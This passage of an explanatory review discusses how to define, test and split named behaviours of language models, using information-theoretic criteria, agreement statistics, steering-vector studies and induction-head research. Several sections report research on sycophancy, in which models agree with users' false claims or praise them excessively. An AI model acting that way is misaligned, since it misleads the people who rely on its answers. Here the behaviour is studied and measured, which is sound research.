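The 0.21 bits are a lower bound on the mutual information with the whole output, because a list is only one feature of an answer. Knowing that the prompt asked for advice also helps predict the answer's subject and length. Obvious rules can therefore meet the criterion easily. For example, the rule that a prompt in French gets an answer in French provides a great deal of information about the output, but it doesn't need a new category.

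The result also depends on which prompts we draw. Holtzman and colleagues consider drawing uniformly from all possible inputs, most of which are gibberish. A rule about requests for advice would be nearly useless on that sample, even if it worked well on the prompts people write.

### How short the description is

The second criterion comes from the principle of minimum description length, which favours explanations that are short and still explain a lot. The best behaviour is the *B* that minimises

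|*C*(*B*)| + *α* *H*(*M*(*X*, *R*) | *B*(*X*))

*C* is a code that turns a behaviour into a string of zeros and ones, and |*C*(*B*)| is the length of that string. The entropy is the same as before. *α* sets how much weight the outputs get relative to the description, and we can think of it as the number of outputs we want to describe.

The sentence "Answers to requests for advice usually contain a numbered list" has 62 characters, or about 500 bits at eight bits per character. It saves 0.21 bits per answer, so the savings match its length after about 2,300 answers. A rule with many exceptions would take longer to state, so it would have to save more. A list of odd outputs grows with every entry and saves nothing on prompts that aren't in it.

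The length depends on the code used, and the value of *α* is a choice, so the formula is better for comparing two rules than for setting a threshold. Holtzman and colleagues offer it as part of a working definition and do not calculate it for a real behaviour.

If we judged behaviours by mutual information alone, the best "behaviour" would be the model itself, because under greedy decoding a copy of the model predicts every output perfectly. Holtzman and colleagues call this case degenerate, since it explains everything without helping anyone understand the model.

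Counting the description length penalises the copy heavily, because seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 112 billion bits. But if the answers have an entropy of 1,000 bits each, the copy saves 112 billion bits over 112 million answers, so a large enough *α* favours it again. Holtzman and colleagues therefore also want a behaviour to point to regularities that suggest new hypotheses, which neither formula measures.

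### Testing a candidate

The first test is whether the rule predicts answers to new prompts. A saving measured on the prompts that suggested the rule is probably too high, especially if the researcher tried many rules. Suppose that on new prompts, 30% of requests for advice get a list, compared with 16.7% of other prompts. The saving is then only 0.014 bits per answer, and it takes about 35,000 answers to save as many bits as it takes to state the rule.

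People who apply the label should also agree on which outputs it fits. This is easy for numbered lists and much harder for sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of recurring habits in chat models, cites work by Batzner and colleagues that found five different ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature. Two careful readers could therefore disagree just because they use different definitions.

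Raw agreement can also mislead. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, had GPT-5 label conversations as sycophantic or not, and a human annotator agreed with it on 88% of 100 examples. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Baez and colleagues used datasets with equal numbers of both classes, so chance agreement was about 50%, and their 88% agreement gives a *κ* of about 0.76, which is fairly good. If a label fit only 6% of texts, two people who applied it at random at that rate would agree 89% of the time, so 88% agreement would be no better than chance. Their check also compared one person with a model, so it does not show that two people would agree.

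Stability across samples is more about the search than the rule. If a researcher repeats the whole search on different prompts, the same category should reappear, as the clusters in OLMo 2 did. The category's description should also name the decoding method, because a pattern can depend on it, as the empty translations showed. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found that 82% of a Pythia model's continuations of 16,000 sentence openings fell into repetition, but this figure applies to greedy decoding.

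The last test is whether the pattern recurs in other models, because a general vocabulary needs categories that also apply to future architectures. A pattern can fail this test and still be real. ChatGPT's goblins, for example, were a consistent habit of a few related models, and a name for them is useful to the people who work on those models.

### What simple statistics already predict

The best evidence on recurrence also sets a standard for new categories. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small models with three architectures: a Transformer, RWKV (a recurrent network) and Mamba (a newer type called a state-space model). They trained each one from six random starting points and saved it 73 times per run, which gave 1,314 checkpoints. Including existing Pythia and GPT-2 models, they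 analysed 1,418 checkpoints.

At each checkpoint, they measured the probability the model gave to words in web sentences absent from its training data. They then tried to predict the logarithm of this probability from three statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words.

Together, these statistics explained up to 98% of the variation, with the peak early in training, when word frequency has its strongest effect. The fit then fell, most of all for the largest models, but after the first 128 steps at the latest, the statistics always explained at least half of the variation. The fit was almost the same on 39,474 words that Michaelov and colleagues had left out when fitting the prediction.

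All the models also went through the same phases, first matching the frequencies of single words and then moving towards those of longer sequences. From step 80 onwards, the new models' predictions at the same step had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between architectures. This is strong evidence of recurrence, although the Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 170 million parameters and trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

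A new category should therefore predict something that simple counts do not. Suppose a baseline built from the corpus already predicts a numbered list in 50% of answers to requests for advice and 10% of other answers. The true rates are 60% and 6.7%, so the researcher's rule saves only about 0.015 bits per answer over the baseline. It would take about 34,000 answers to save as many bits as are needed to state the rule, compared with 2,300 without a baseline.

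Michaelov and colleagues measured single words in human text, so their results give no baseline for lists in chat answers. A researcher would have to build one, for example by counting how often lists follow requests for advice in the post-training data. Not all of the unexplained variation needs a new category, either. Michaelov and colleagues point out that models may be sensitive to sequences longer than five words and to kinds of similarity that their measure misses.

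### Categories that reflect the observer

One objection to this approach is that people name what they happen to notice. Holtzman and colleagues acknowledge that most named behaviours are failures, such as repetition loops and empty translations. They see people's ability to spot text that is almost but not quite right as an advantage, but it also fills the vocabulary with names for defects. An unremarkable habit, such as giving background before answering, may never get a name even if it affects far more answers.

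Expectations can also lead researchers to label a harmless property a defect. Many researchers found that the word vectors inside large models tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy, and treated this as a flaw to fix. According to Holtzman and colleagues, later work suggests that anisotropy may not limit what models can express and may even help them. Researchers now have good reason to stop calling it a deficiency, though the observation itself still holds.

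If a category predicts new outputs, it does not matter how someone thought of it. The way people come up with categories still matters for the vocabulary as a whole, because testing the named behaviours cannot reveal the ones nobody named. Automated searches can find some of these.

Holtzman and colleagues also argue that categories such as copying should outlast today's architectures. They expect any successor to show patterns that people can perceive, because developers train models to imitate things that people understand. The agreement across three architectures gives this argument some support.

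Another problem is that labels written by a language model can score well even when they describe features of a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to Pythia models and to copies with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially for larger models.

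These descriptions may have been accurate, since features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. But an accurate description does not show that training taught the model the pattern. A high score shows only that a label fits the text, which may have regularities of its own.

Heap and colleagues recommend running the same procedure on randomised models as a routine check. A comparison of two models' outputs can include a similar check, in which the researcher mixes the outputs, splits them at random into two groups, and repeats the whole search. The number of "differences" the search reports between the random groups shows how many it finds by chance.

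### One name for several mechanisms

The same output can also come from different processes. Mahaut and Franzon collected prompts after which a Pythia model started looping on its own, then made a second set that already contained the repeated sequence twice, so that the model would copy it. Both sets produced the same repeated text. But the model's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops, while in the copied ones it started low and rose with each repetition. Some attention heads contributed to both kinds of loop and others to only one.

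"Repetition loop" can still be a reasonable category if the loops have two different causes inside the model, since one rule can predict them well either way. The causes matter to someone who wants to prevent the loops, because a remedy for one kind may not work on the other. Splitting the category also increases the description length, since two rules take more bits to state than one, so a split is worthwhile only if distinguishing the two kinds improves prediction or control.

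Sycophancy meets this condition. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated agreement with a user's false claims from exaggerated praise of the user. They calculated a steering vector for each, in the same way as a persona vector. Adding the vector for one behaviour made the model do it more often but hardly changed how often it did the other. The result held in three models from two families. Training a model to give less exaggerated praise may therefore not reduce its agreement with false claims.

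They also distinguished false agreement from agreement with a correct claim. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model repeats the 5, it is being sycophantic, but if the user claims 6 and the model repeats that, it is correct. The model echoes the user in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the arithmetic. In the early layers of one model, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical (a cosine similarity of about 0.99), but by layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07.

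Baez and colleagues tried to split agreement further, into giving up a correct fact under pressure (factual sycophancy) and giving up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. They trained a classifier to recognise the first kind from a model's activations, then tested it on the second. Its score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.98 to 0.91 in Google's Gemma 3, but from 0.91 to 0.61 in Llama 3.1. The steering vectors for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama.

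Separating opinion sycophancy from factual sycophancy seems useful for Llama, while merging them makes more sense for Gemma. In Llama, steering with separate vectors reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a combined vector. For factual sycophancy, the gap was smaller, at 9% versus 11%. Baez and colleagues caution that the two sets of conversations may still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which could make the two kinds look more distinct than they are.

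### Copying and induction heads

In-context copying, in which a model repeats text from its own prompt, remained a category even as its explanation changed. Developers of earlier summarisation systems had added a special component for copying. Others had already reported copying in recurrent networks when Al-Rfou and colleagues observed in 2019 that Transformers copied without such a component. According to Holtzman and colleagues, this observation helped researchers find the attention heads responsible, and then induction heads.

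An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes that token more probable as the next one. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", then at the next "w" the head attends to the earlier "ax" and makes "ax" more probable. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports such heads in all eight small open models it examined. The strongest head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on a standard test, where a random head would score about 0.01.

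The attention heads' presence was more consistent across models than their causal role. Switching off the strongest head clearly reduced copying in three of the models but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Switching off another part of the same layer, which processes each token separately, reduced copying about as much or more.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divide copying into two mechanisms in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. With the token heads switched off, Llama 2 could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. With the concept heads switched off, it could still copy nonsense but got worse at translations, synonyms and antonyms. It could still copy ordinary English words in both cases, because either type of head can copy them.

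When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads and asked for an exact copy of a sentence, the model paraphrased it instead. Someone who had only seen the intact model copy English sentences would have had no reason to suspect two copying routes, so the choice of test material determined whether the split was visible. The results were less clear for Pythia than for the other three models.

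Researchers had credited induction heads with in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that researchers had used this term for two different measurements. Most meant a model's accuracy on a task after it sees a few examples, but an influential 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

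Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, in 12 models. Switching off function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on the tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, switching off induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads, provided the main function-vector heads stayed on. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt recommend calling that measure "token-loss difference" and using "in-context learning" only for performance on the tasks.

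They also observed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and speculated that simple copying helps the model learn the more complex mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) tested how much the two depend on each other by leaving out of the training loss any token that an induction head could predict. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads but could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, so strong copying does not seem necessary, though copying may help.

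Similar names can also hide differences. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern instead of a literal sequence. They are different heads from ordinary induction heads. They have more in common with function-vector heads, which also sit in the middle layers, attend mainly to the last item of each example, and contribute to learning relational tasks. The paper suggests that the output of symbolic induction heads can count as a function vector, so these two categories are better candidates for a merger than the two kinds of induction head.
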